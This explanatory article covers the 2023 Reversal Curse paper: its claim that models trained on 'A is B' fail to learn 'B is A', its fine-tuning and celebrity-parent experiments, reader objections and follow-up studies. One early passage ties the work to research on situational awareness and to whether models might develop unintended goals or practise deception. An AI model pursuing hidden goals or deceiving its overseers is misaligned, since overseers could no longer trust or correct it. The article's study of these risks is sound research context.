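# The 2023 Reversal Curse Paper: Its Claim, Experiments and Reception

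## What did the paper claim, and where did the question come from?

The reversal curse is the failure of language models to use a fact in the reverse of the order in which they learned it. Suppose a model's training text includes the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", and the name always comes before the description. The model may learn to answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" correctly. But it fails to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", giving Tereshkova's name no more probability than a random name. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported this effect in *The Reversal Curse* and summarized it in the subtitle: models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

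Tereshkova is only an illustration, because ordinary text mentions her in both orders. For the main test, the authors invented people who could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data, such as Uriah Hawthorne, composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Seven researchers wrote the paper, including Lukas Berglund, who designed two of its three experiments, and Owain Evans of the University of Oxford, who managed the project.

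### Facts in the training text and facts in the prompt

The claim concerns autoregressive language models, the family to which OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama-1 belong. Such a model works through text from left to right and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps. For three tokens,

p(x₁x₂x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁x₂),

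where the bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the tokens which actually came next become more probable.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes the training signal one-directional. Training on "A is B" directly raises the probability of B after A, but it does not directly raise the probability of A after B, which the model relies on to answer a question that mentions B and has A as its answer. Mathematically, the first probability can rise without the second. One might still expect both to rise, because models learn a great deal from their training text that no single sentence states.

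Developers usually pretrain a model on a huge body of text, and then they or their customers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Berglund and colleagues tested fine-tuning because pretraining a model for the purpose would have cost too much.

A model can also get a fact from its prompt, without any training. Researchers call such a fact in-context, meaning that it is in the text the model processes while answering, and the weights don't change. A fact from training is available only through the weights. Models reverse in-context facts almost without error, so the curse affects only facts that a model has to recall from training.

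### A by-product of research on situational awareness

Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland came across the effect while working on an earlier paper, *Taken out of context* (2023), to which all seven *Reversal Curse* authors contributed. The team wanted to help forecast when language models might develop situational awareness, a potentially dangerous capability that they defined in terms of "self-locating knowledge", roughly what a model has learned about itself and its circumstances. They looked for a simpler, more easily measured ability that situational awareness probably requires. They chose out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from facts that were learned in training and do not appear in the prompt.

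Some of this reasoning worked. In one test, a model answered in German, as it should have, after combining facts from two separate fine-tuning documents. Berglund, Tong and colleagues discussed the result on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers debate their work. One of them explained that the model did this only when the training set contained at least ten paraphrases of every fact, and that the team did not really understand why paraphrases help.

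The reversal failure seems odd given that success, since a model that can combine information from two documents should be able to reverse a single sentence. The contrast may be weaker than it seems, because the paraphrases probably put the key words of each fact in different orders. The author who raised this possibility doubted that it was enough to explain the result.

In the discussion of their earlier paper, *On measuring situational awareness in LLMs*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues told a reader that a separate paper on a "Curse of Reversal" would be out soon.

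One author said in the LessWrong thread that the larger question behind the work on reversal was which out-of-context inferences are possible and which happen in practice. If models can combine information from scattered training documents, they might reach conclusions that surprise the people who trained them, including conclusions about their own situation. The same author connected this with whether models could develop goals or practise deception that nobody had intended. Knowing about a simple inference that models reliably fail to make helps anyone trying to judge that risk. Two other research projects found the same failure at about the same time.

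### The formal claim

Write *n* for a name, *d* for the description that the training text attaches to it, and *n*ᵣ for a name chosen at random. The reversal curse holds if, after training on "*n* is *d*",

P(*n* | *d*) is no higher than P(*n*ᵣ | *d*).

When the prompt contains the description, the right name is no more probable than a random wrong one. The comparison uses a random name because fine-tuning on a set of invented people can make all their names more likely, whatever the question. The model has linked the right name to the description only if that name becomes more likely by a larger amount than the others.

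Berglund and colleagues claimed that their models had learned nothing in the reverse direction, which is a much stronger claim than that the models get the answer wrong. A model could miss the right name every time and still give it a much higher probability than other names, which would mean it had learned something.

They described the failure in two ways. The more striking one is that training falls short at logical deduction. If A and B are the same thing, then "B is A" follows from "A is B" by the symmetry of identity. A traditional knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, preserves this symmetry. GPT-4 draws the inference easily when "A is B" is in the prompt, so ignorance of the logic can't explain the failure.

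The authors presented this account as a simplification. Researchers can't directly test whether a model has deduced "B is A". They can observe only the model's output, which training shapes to match what people would write, and what people write is not always true. A model could in principle have made the inference during training and still not produce it when prompted.

So they offered a description in terms of meta-learning. A system meta-learns when it picks up general patterns that shape what it then learns from each new example. The pattern at issue is that facts stated in one order tend to turn up in the other order too. The authors stated it precisely. Let D be the distribution from which the training text comes. Take a sentence "*n* is *d*" that occurs in it, and compare a name *n*′ and a description *d*′ that both occur there but that someone has paired at random. Then

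P_D("*d* is *n*") > P_D("*d*′ is *n*′").

When a sentence of the form "*n* is *d*" occurs, the reversed sentence "*d* is *n*" is more likely to occur too, because people vary their word order, often within a single document. For example, one sentence might introduce Tereshkova by name and the next might begin with "the first woman in space". A good meta-learner would therefore raise the probability of "*d* is *n*" after training on "*n* is *d*", but the models in the experiments did not.

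Meta-learning better describes what the authors measured. It is a claim about output probabilities, which can be observed, so there is no need to decide what a model may have inferred without showing it. The standard is also lower, since a learned tendency need only make the right name somewhat more likely, whereas a valid deduction would make it nearly certain. The claim does depend on an assumption about ordinary text, which the authors justified by appealing to the way people write.

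### What changed between the 2023 and 2024 texts

The paper's emphasis changed across its versions. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) posted the abstract and introduction of *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* online on 23 September 2023. They wrote in the abstract that models show "a basic failure of logical deduction", and they described GPT-4's trouble naming the children of celebrities' parents in nearly the same words. Their example was Olaf Scholz, "the ninth Chancellor of Germany". A workshop version of *The Reversal Curse*, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year, kept both the example and the phrase.

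By the May 2024 version, the abstract no longer mentioned a failure of deduction, but it still stated that models do not generalize a common pattern in their training data. The authors had added that models can deduce the reverse when "A is B" appears in the prompt, and they had replaced Scholz with Tereshkova as the example. She also appears in the abstract that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) published at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference.

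The introduction changed far less. In the September version, the authors already presented deduction as only "one perspective", called it a simplification and reported that models can reverse a fact in the prompt. They later added one small hedge, changing their claim that a reversed sentence is "more likely" to appear to "intuitively more likely". The first abstract therefore made a bolder claim than the introduction published with it supported.

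A weakness of the Scholz example is that it depends on where the count of chancellors begins, while "the first woman to travel to space" needs no such convention. J.W. Brewer, commenting on *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, observed that Scholz is the ninth chancellor only if the count begins with the Federal Republic in 1949. Counting from German unification in 1871, the ninth was Friedrich Ebert.

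### Can "is" be reversed?

Brewer's point was about one description, but other readers objected to the whole schema. A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* responded to the phrase about logical deduction by saying that, in English, "A is B" does not imply "B is A". For example, "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple", nor does "Ben is swimming" imply "swimming is Ben".

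Readers of Language Log had the same thought. One, posting as John from Cincinnati, noted that "Socrates is a man" puts Socrates in a group, and nobody concludes from it that "man" means the same as "Socrates". On this view, the models were right not to reverse the statement. Another, Seth, added that some statements with "is" are true only for a time, such as one naming the current president. Another LessWrong commenter went through ten of their own recent tweets containing "A is B", found ten different meanings of "is", and argued that a model would be wrong to store "A is B" and "B is A" as the same thing.

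The critics are right that in English "A is B" does not always imply "B is A", and the wording of the September abstract made the complaint fair. It applies less to the experiments, because Berglund and colleagues meant each invented description, such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", to pick out exactly one person. On Language Log, Dennis Paul Himes pointed out that the grammatical article is the clue, since "the composer of" signals identity while "a man" signals membership. Thomas Shaw agreed that the invented examples are unambiguous. He also thought that a model that reversed every sentence would be just as bad as one that reversed none, since a system that reasons should be able to tell which sentences can be reversed.

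When one of the paper's authors pointed the "apple" commenter to the experiment's design, the commenter kept the objection but narrowed it. The commenter now agreed that people would reverse the Hawthorne sentence correctly and that a good enough model should too, but argued that people do so using many specific patterns, such as "(person) is (creator) of (work)", and that a model that fails must lack detailed knowledge about composers or chancellors. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that GPT-3 models could reverse the same invented facts when they were given in the prompt, so the models evidently had whatever knowledge of composers the task required.

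The authors' other reply does not depend on unique descriptions. Even if most relations cannot be reversed, seeing A and B together is evidence that the two are connected. One author gave the example of "A mothered B", which does not mean that B mothered A but does make sentences such as "B knows A" or "B is related to A" more likely. Even a weak association should raise A's probability when B is in the prompt. If doubt about the meaning of "is" were limiting the models, the increase would be small, but the authors' statistical tests detected no increase.

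This reply leaves one part of the objection unanswered. The "apple" commenter had also argued that the absence of "B is A" from the training text is itself evidence against it. Another reader imagined 20,000 people all saying "A is B" and none saying "B is A", and thought a model would be right to infer that something was going on. Absence alone cannot explain the result, because the training text never joins the description to the random name either, in any order. After many repetitions of the forward sentence, the absence of the reverse might be conspicuous enough to count specifically against the right name. But to leave the right name about as likely as a random one, this effect would have to cancel the association almost exactly in models of very different sizes, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

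Jeon and colleagues later warned that the "A is B" shorthand can mislead, because the effect is not confined to the verb "is" and swapping the two terms does not always produce a valid reversal. They instead write the learned fact as A *R* B, where *R* is any relation, and the test as B *R*⁻¹ A, where *R*⁻¹ is its inverse. If *R* is "is the parent of", then *R*⁻¹ is "is the child of". When the learned fact does not support a reversed statement, as with the apple, a model that produced one would be making a different mistake, which they call over-reversal.

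## Can a model fine-tuned on facts in one order answer in the other?

In the paper's main test, Experiment 1, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities and then asked about each fact in both orders. One was Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". GPT-4 made up her name and her work.

### From training sentence to test question

The fact about Barrington went into a group in which the name always comes before the description. GPT-4 produced 30 versions of the fact by filling in templates; in one, she is "the acclaimed director of the virtual reality masterpiece". Each version was a separate short training document, and no document mentioned more than one celebrity.

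The researchers tested the fine-tuned model with questions and sentence openings whose wording they had kept out of training. In ten of these prompts, such as one beginning "Ever heard of Daphne Barrington?", the model was given Barrington's name and had to supply her description. In ten others, such as "Who is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'?", it was given the description and had to supply her name. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the model output its most probable token at each step, and they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

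Some of the test wording may also have appeared in training. The phrase "known far and wide for being" is both in the paper's example of a training sentence about Barrington and in its list of held-out wordings. Such an overlap would raise scores only for questions in the trained order, so it doesn't undermine the main finding.

The full dataset covered 90 invented people in three subsets of 30. NameToDescription, which included Barrington, had 900 documents with the name first, 30 for each fact. DescriptionToName, which included the composer Uriah Hawthorne, also had 900, all with the description first. The third subset, Both, had 1,800 documents, 30 in each order for each fact.

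The authors included the facts in the Both subset as a hint and never tested the models on them. A model that sees 30 people described in both orders might learn that facts in this dataset are reversible and apply that to Barrington. Pretraining should already have taught it this pattern, but the authors allowed that models might treat synthetic sentences from GPT-4 differently from ordinary text.

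The largest model, GPT-3-175B, has 175 billion parameters, or weights. It had the following exact-match accuracy:

| Training subset | Questions in the trained order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| NameToDescription | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| DescriptionToName | 96.7% | 0.1% |

GPT-3 could not name Barrington from her description, but it almost always named Hawthorne and the others in his subset from theirs. It therefore had no general difficulty producing unfamiliar names or answering questions that begin with a description, and failed only when the training documents had used the opposite order.

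The 50.0% is partly a result of the scoring. A description, unlike a name, can be worded correctly in many ways, so a model that leaves out the word "acclaimed" may get no credit for an otherwise correct answer.

Guessing at random among the 30 names in NameToDescription, Barrington's subset, would be right 3.3% of the time, so GPT-3 did worse than guessing. This is probably because it had learned from the other two subsets to answer descriptions with a set of names that includes no one from NameToDescription.

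### Does the right name become any more likely?

Exact-match accuracy records only the model's top answer. "The Reversal Curse" therefore also measures the probability the model gave the correct name, the comparison its formal definition calls for.

For Barrington, they averaged the log-probability of "Daphne Barrington" as the answer across the ten prompts that contain her description, then did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name. Repeating this for every fact in NameToDescription gave 30 averages for correct names and 30 for wrong ones. They tested GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, fine-tuning each size three times with different random seeds, for a total of twelve runs.

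In the first run of the largest model, the mean log-probability was −10.47 for the right names and −10.28 for the wrong ones. Converted back into probabilities, these are

e^(−10.47) ≈ 0.000028 and e^(−10.28) ≈ 0.000034.

Given a description, the model typically assigned a probability of about 28 in a million to the right name and about 34 in a million to a wrong one.

"The Reversal Curse" tests whether such a gap could be due to chance with a paired t-test, which looks at the average difference between matched values. The p-value for this run was 0.81, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 81% of the time. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the two whole distributions, gave 0.59. Neither test gave a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, in any of the twelve runs. The lowest was 0.07, in a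 run of the 6.7-billion-parameter model where the wrong name was about 2.6 times as likely as the right one.

The right name scored slightly lower than the wrong one in 11 of the 12 runs. Twelve coin tosses would split that unevenly less than 1% of the time, but the runs are not independent, because they all use the same 30 facts. If the right names happen to be a little longer or rarer than the wrong ones, they will score lower every time.

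The choice of wrong names might also have biased the comparison. Berglund and colleagues say they drew these names from the fine-tuning set, but not from which subset. If some came from DescriptionToName, the model had been trained to produce those names after a description, which would give them an advantage over Barrington's. Either effect could hide a small gain for the right name.

With only thirty pairs, the test could also easily have missed a doubling of the right name's probability relative to the wrong one's. The reported differences and p-values imply that, in most runs, the right name would have had to be roughly three to five times as likely as the wrong one for the difference to be significant. A doubling would not have helped the model much, since it would raise the probability only from 28 to 56 in a million, and a name that a model actually outputs usually has a probability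 thousands of times higher. The test is therefore good evidence that the models formed no useful link from description to name, but weaker evidence that they formed no link at all.

*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) replaced the small original dataset with 5,000 new training examples and 500 test examples. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) kept the original celebrities as one of its four datasets.

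### Attempts to make reversal appear

Berglund and colleagues acknowledged that a negative result is hard to prove because a setting they had not tried might work, so they searched for one that did. In the discussion of *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, one of them explained that they wanted a model to infer the reversed fact without having seen any document that gives it in that order. Adding sentences that put Barrington's description first would probably have produced the right answers, but the model would no longer have had to infer the reversed fact.

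The researchers first varied the training settings. On the 350-million-parameter model, they tried 20 combinations of learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and batch size, the number of documents used in each update. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero with every combination. They then tried 12 combinations on Llama-7b, the Llama-1 model with 7 billion parameters, and saw the same pattern.

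More data did not help either. A larger dataset had 100 facts in each subset and 100 paraphrases of each fact in each order used, or 40,000 documents in total. After one run on the 350-million-parameter model, accuracy on DescriptionToName was 99.9% in the trained order and zero in reverse. On NameToDescription it was 9.8% in the trained order and zero in reverse. The paper suggests that the 9.8% was lower than in the original experiment because more varied phrasing made an exact match harder. The same-order score for descriptions is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

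In another experiment, the authors applied prompt tuning to Llama-7b, using only 30 variations of the sentence about Barrington. This method leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts only a short series of vectors placed before the input, which act as an artificial prompt. The authors averaged the results over ten random seeds. The model did well on new wordings in the trained order. To test the reverse order, they compared how well it predicted Barrington's name after her own description and after descriptions of other people. The two results were almost the same.

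That comparison addresses the worry about wrong names, because the name stays the same and only the description changes. But the test covers only one fact, and prompt tuning is an unusual way to teach a model.

A LessWrong commenter, Max H, thought that Experiment 1 showed the limits of fine-tuning more than the model's. Max H argued that a strong model has learned in pretraining that an unfamiliar name probably belongs to a private or made-up person, and fine-tuning has to overcome that expectation. Max H therefore predicted that fine-tuning would work better on weaker models. Owain Evans replied that the team had already tested a model with only 350 million parameters. The results for Hawthorne's subset also count against the objection, because there fine-tuning did teach GPT-3 to name unfamiliar people.

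Max H also proposed richer training text, in which a sentence beginning "She also wrote" follows one naming Barrington as the director. The pronoun would refer to her and come after the title. Evans replied that such text contains both orders, so success with it would not be a counterexample.

### The same questions with the fact in the prompt

The questions or the invented names might have caused the models' failures. To check this, "The Reversal Curse" put each fact in the prompt and asked GPT-3 to reverse it. For example, the prompt stated that Barrington was the director of "A Journey Through Time" and then asked who the director was. Three solved examples preceded each question.

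The 350-million-parameter model scored 96.67% (29 out of 30) when reversing a description-first statement. It scored 100% in the other direction, and the three larger models scored 100% in both. Even the smallest model could therefore interpret the questions and write the names.

This control is much easier than the main test in one respect, because the fact is in the prompt and the model can copy the name from a few words back. After fine-tuning, it has to retrieve the name from its weights, given only the description. The control rules out confusion about the task, so the failure lies in what training stored or in how the model retrieves it.

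### Reversing instructions

Experiment 3 used instructions for answering questions instead of the earlier descriptions of people. One set had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" and the other had the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Both call for the same behaviour, but only the first puts the question before the answer, which is the order they come in when someone asks the model a question.

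Each dataset contained 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included a worked example, with the question followed by its answer. The other 100 pairs had no worked examples, and their questions served as the test.

This is a much stronger hint than the 30 facts in Both. A model trained on the answer-first instructions is given 1,000 of them paired with an example in the opposite order. To answer the last 100 questions, it only has to treat their instructions the same way.

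The authors fine-tuned Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, training separate copies on question-first and answer-first instructions. At every size, accuracy on the test questions was above 80% after question-first training and below 7% after answer-first training. After searching for good settings, they trained each size for 20 passes through the data with five random seeds. Accuracy on the answer-first set fluctuated between 0 and 7% without settling.

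Guessing could explain the 7% accuracy, even though a random choice among 1,100 answers would be right only about 0.1% of the time. The answers are related in meaning to the questions, so if a question asks for a book, a model can respond with any book title it saw in training. If 15 titles would fit, it will be right about 7% of the time without having linked that question to its answer. The lack of steady improvement also fits guessing better than learning. But this experiment used only exact-match scoring, so it can't rule out a faint association as directly as the log-probabilities in Experiment 1 do.

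### Did the training format cause the failure?

In *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (November 2023), the writer Andrew Mayne objected to how the training data was prepared. *The Reversal Curse* had split each document into a "prompt", the opening of the sentence, and a "completion", the rest. Mayne left the prompt empty and put the whole text in the completion. With data in this form, he got a ChatGPT model to name Tom Cruise as the author of a book that Cruise never wrote.

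The split could matter a great deal, because developers often train a model only on the completion. The log-probability of a whole sentence is the sum of two parts:

log P(name, description) = log P(name) + log P(description | name).

Training on the completion alone raises only the second part. The model would not be trained to write "Daphne Barrington", so its failure to produce her name might have little to do with reversal.

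One of the paper's authors replied in the LessWrong thread that they had trained on both parts and that the appendix said so, though not as clearly as it could have. The training objective therefore already included both terms of the sum. Daniel Paleka, who had brought Mayne's experiment into the thread, then withdrew his original comment and wondered what difference the empty prompt could have made.

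The reply also partly answers another commenter, who distrusted the results because labelled pairs seemed unlike the way models normally learn. The authors trained on every token, so their fine-tuning had the same objective as pretraining, though on far less text. Later experiments would have to test whether facts learned in pretraining behave the same way.

The author pointed out that Mayne's positive result came from training on a single name, so the model might have become more likely to say "Tom Cruise" whatever the question. Paleka added that the method had worked for Cruise but not for Uriah Hawthorne. This fits the author's explanation, though a famous name differs from an invented one in other ways too. To show a real reversal, Mayne would have needed to use several names and several books, and to check that each book made its own author more likely than the others.

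Paleka worried more broadly about research that relies on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not guarantee that the service will stay the same, and could start training on the reverse direction as well if that improved performance. Outside researchers might not notice, and their experiments would then be worthless. The Llama-1 results don't have this weakness, because Berglund and colleagues ran that training themselves.

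## Why did GPT-4 name Tom Cruise's mother but not her son?

In Experiment 2, Berglund and colleagues tested models on real celebrities instead of invented ones. They did no fine-tuning, so the models' answers depended on their ordinary training. GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer when asked who Tom Cruise's mother was, but could not name Cruise when asked who Pfeiffer's son was. The researchers suspected that GPT-4's training text mostly mentions Cruise before his mother, as a biography of him would.

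### How the researchers arrived at 79% and 33%

The researchers asked GPT-4 to name the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb, which gave them 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent, ten times per pair, and counted a pair as a success if it named the celebrity at least once.

The researchers gave the model ten tries to name a parent's celebrity child, because the parent might have other children and naming one of them would also be correct. They set the temperature to 1, which makes the model choose its words partly at random, so a later try could produce a different child.

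GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time and the child 33% of the time, but these percentages have different denominators. The 79% comes from 2,000 questions, two about each of 1,000 celebrities, for which GPT-4 named 1,573 parents. The 33% is the share of those 1,573 parent-child pairs for which it named the child, or about 519. The pairs include only parents GPT-4 had already named, so its score for naming the parents in them is necessarily 100%.

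Keeping only the facts that a model got right in one direction tends to make the other direction look worse, but this selection can't explain a gap this large. If the two kinds of question were equally hard, and success on one were unrelated to success on the other, GPT-4 would still have named about 79% of the children.

A bigger worry is that some of the parents GPT-4 named may be wrong. The paper describes no check of its answers against another source. If GPT-4 made up a parent, the question about that parent's child had no right answer, and the researchers would have counted a failed reversal. The list also changes from one run to another. In *CIS 7000 Project 1*, students asked GPT-4 about the same 1,000 celebrities and got 1,515 pairs.

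Berglund and colleagues also give a lower score for naming the child, 28%, in the caption to a chart, without explaining the difference. GPT-3.5's score in the same chart is an average over ten answers per pair, so the 28% is probably GPT-4's average too, while the 33% counts every pair with at least one right answer. If so, GPT-4's answers hardly varied from one try to the next. Had every pair had a 28% chance of success on each independent try, the share with at least one success would have been

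1 − 0.72¹⁰ ≈ 96%.

The 33% figure means that GPT-4 named roughly the same third of the celebrities every time and almost never named the others. Naming a sibling instead therefore probably explains few of its failures, since a model that could name all of a parent's children would have named the celebrity on some of the ten tries.

The Decoder's *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son* says the model could reproduce 519 facts in only one direction. The Reversal Curse paper contains no such count. Since 519 is 33% of the 1,573 pairs, it may instead be the number that GPT-4 got right in both directions, which would leave about 1,054 that it got right in only one.

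### Was GPT-4 refusing to answer?

GPT-4 might have been able to name Pfeiffer's son but withheld the answer. OpenAI had trained it further as a chat assistant, and "The Reversal Curse" suggests that this training might have taught it to avoid revealing information about individuals, including celebrities' parents. When The Decoder's reporter tried the question, GPT-4 replied that it respected the privacy of people who are not public figures. Such a policy would affect the two questions differently, because one is about a film star and the other is about a private person.

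To test whether privacy training explained the gap, the researchers ran the same pairs on Llama-1 models, which had only been pretrained and not trained to refuse. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, as was GPT-3.5. The paper shows these results in a bar chart without exact figures. Privacy training therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have lowered GPT-4's score. The Llama-1 results also reduce the concern about selection, because the researchers had selected the pairs using GPT-4, not Llama-1.

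The Llama-1 scores have their own weakness, which is that they don't account for siblings. For these models, the researchers measured the probability of the correct name instead of sampling ten answers. If a parent has three children and a model gives each name equal probability, the celebrity gets only a third of the probability, even if the model has learned the whole family. The question about a mother or father has only one correct answer, so its score isn't lowered in this way. This may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because a model has usually learned the most about the famous child.

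### Word order or obscurity?

The authors called Experiment 2 "not a direct test" of the reversal curse because they did not know what was in the models' training data. To attribute a particular failure to the curse, they would have to know that the training text mentions the parent only after the celebrity. They assumed that this order is more common but did not count how often each order occurs. Other researchers had already located mentions of people and things in the training data of two open models, GPT-J and Bloom, and the authors suggested that these results could help find facts that occur in only one order.

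Even with such a count, the questions would still differ in a second way, because "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" starts from a very famous name and the reverse question starts from an obscure one. The controlled test used invented people, so fame could not favour either direction.

Readers of *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"* quickly noticed the problem. One, jefftk, suggested that information about the family is "indexed" under the celebrity, and predicted that people would show the same pattern. Andrew Clough explained why searching from the parent is harder. Anyone who hears "Tom Cruise" can assume that the speaker means the famous one. But no Mary Lee Pfeiffer is famous in her own right, so someone asked about her son would have to go through the children of every woman with that name until they found a famous one.

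Caspar Oesterheld expected people to do better on the reverse question. Many names are easy to recognize but hard to produce, so more people might recall Cruise on hearing his mother's name than could name her. Owain Evans said the team would include the results if anyone ran the experiment on people.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe a test on the US national anthem. In March 2024 they quoted a line to GPT-4 and asked for the next one, which it gave correctly. When they quoted that next line and asked for the one before it, GPT-4 gave the wrong line. Meta's Llama-2 Chat also succeeded forwards and failed backwards. Both lines come from the same well-known song, so neither a difference in fame nor a concern for privacy explains the failure. This is a single example, but it shows that a model can fail backwards on text it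 can recite forwards.

The same researchers also tested models they had pretrained themselves with questions about real celebrities and their parents. Pretraining the models let them change the order of the training text. They trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens in the normal order. They trained another model of the same size on half of that text, once as written and once backwards. In 5% of the backwards text, they kept proper names intact, so that "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" did not turn into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". They counted a question as answered correctly if any of ten answers was right.

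| Training text | Naming the parent | Naming the celebrity child |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order only | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Normal and reversed order | 3.8% | 10.4% |

The parents were equally obscure for both models, and the second model was trained on only half as much distinct text. Yet it named the child more than twice as often as the first, and scored about the same on naming the parent. This is better evidence than GPT-4's 33% score for naming the child that word order limits what models can recall about real families.

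The table also poses a problem for the original interpretation, because the normally trained model shows no gap between the two directions. With only one try the gap was small, 1.6% against 0.9%. Both scores are so low that they could easily hide a real difference. Another possible explanation is that celebrities' names are common in training text and so easier for a model to produce, as Oesterheld thought they would be for people, and this advantage may offset the unfavourable word order. The second model's results fit this explanation, because it was trained on text with both orders and was much better at naming the celebrity than the parent.

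### Prompts that recover the answer

When they announced the paper, Berglund and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could sometimes name Pfeiffer's son if the prompt was different. In the discussion under their post, Max H shared a prompt that usually worked. It told GPT-4 to first list some celebrities and their mothers if it did not know the answer.

This prompt works because GPT-4 can recall the fact in the direction it knows, from Cruise to his mother. Once it has written that Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the fact is in its context and easy to reverse. The prompt therefore avoids the reversal curse without showing that the model had stored the reverse link. It also works only if the right celebrity appears in the list, which is likely for Cruise but much less so for a minor actor.

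Another reader spent about ten minutes adjusting a prompt for GPT-3.5, got it to pick Cruise from a list of actors, and took this as evidence that the difficulty is in retrieving the name, not in the logic. That seems right, but a list removes most of the difficulty, because the model can take each actor in turn and recall his mother. The authors' instructions for testing a chatbot rule out such a list. The tester first checks that the model knows the parent, then asks for the child in a separate conversation that never mentions the child's name.

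The prompt's wording may also have affected the main results. The researchers told GPT-4 to answer "I don't know" if it did not know, and one of the prompt's three worked examples gave that answer to a question about Kathy Pratt, who is not a celebrity. Most of the parents in the questions about children are not celebrities either, so the example may have encouraged GPT-4 to give the same answer to those questions.

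Shared surnames, by contrast, can sometimes let a model guess a celebrity from the parent's surname without having linked the two people. The two remaining examples, Barack Obama with Malia Obama and Elon Musk with Maye Musk, are both pairs with a shared surname. Some of the correct answers behind the 33% figure may therefore be guesses. The paper predicted that GPT-4 would fail most reliably on less famous celebrities whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht.

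### Why the Cruise question no longer works as a test

Cruise was a poor choice of example even in 2023. On LessWrong, ryan_greenblatt pointed out that sources call his mother by different names, though he thought most of the other examples were sound. A model might have seen text that mentions her before her son but uses another name, which would not help it answer a question about "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". One author agreed that the example was "not well chosen" and said the team had not known about the problem when they published and should have highlighted a different one. The question also assumes that she has only one son, as Chester Draws hinted in a comment on Language Log. These faults affect one pair out of 1,573, so they have little effect on the overall percentages.

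The example is now too well known to be a good test of newer models. The paper itself contains the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", as an illustration of the word order its authors believed to be rare. Within about a week, Language Log had reprinted the abstract, which includes both questions, and other sites discussed the example too. Any model whose training data includes text from after September 2023 may have learned the answer in the order that the question needs, so a correct answer from such a model is no evidence against the reversal curse. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course, tells students that newer models will probably get the question right, and asks them to compare the study's date with their model's training cutoff.

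None of these later tests measured a 2025 or 2026 model on a full list of celebrities, so the 33% describes only GPT-4 as it was in 2023. Max H predicted that a more capable model could learn to search through celebrities and their mothers without a hint from the user. A model that reasons at length before it answers can do that, and a model with web access can look the parent up. Anyone repeating the experiment today to test only what a model learned in training would need a new list of little-known parents, and would also have to turn off web search and make the model answer immediately.

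## How did researchers respond, and what did later work show?

The paper's experiments did not show what happens when a model learns a fact in pretraining. In the LessWrong discussion of the post by Berglund and colleagues, Max H predicted that word order would matter less, and perhaps not at all, if a strong model learned the facts this way. Two other teams published evidence on this in August and September 2023.

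### Does it also happen in pretraining?

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much a model's answer would change if its training data had included a particular passage, without retraining the model. The team gave a model the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and looked for the training passages that most increased the likelihood of "George Washington". In those passages, a phrase like "first President of the United States" consistently came before Washington's name.

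They then wrote test sentences about things that don't exist, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". A reworded sentence still had high influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and Pfaff's name came last. Putting his name first cut the influence sharply. The remaining influence did not change when they deleted the words about the presidency, so the reversed sentence made "Zorald Pfaff" a little more likely in general without linking the name to the office.

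The same thing happened when a model translated English into Mandarin. The most influential passages mostly had the English first. The team reported that swapping the two languages reduced the influence at least tenfold, although in their printed example it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so the English after it added very little.

These scores estimate how a model would respond to small changes near the end of its training, and they could miss learning that builds up in more complicated ways. Berglund and colleagues found the approximations well justified but noted that the models were private, so outsiders could not repeat the work.

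In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name, followed by facts such as a birth date, university and employer. For half of the people, the training data also included questions that gave some of these facts and asked for the name, together with the answers. The researchers then asked the models the same kinds of questions about the other half.

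Accuracy was near zero, even when the question gave all six facts and asked only for a first name. The training data included reversed questions and answers for 50,000 people, a far stronger hint than Experiment 1 gave with the 30 people in its Both subset. Larger models, more varied wording and data on up to five million people made no difference. Accuracy improved only when the biography gave some facts before first mentioning the name.

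One version of the data repeated the full name at the start of every sentence, so most mentions of the name came after some of the person's facts. Evans had counted such text as containing both orders, but models trained on it still failed, probably because they could copy the name from earlier in the text without learning to recall it from the facts.

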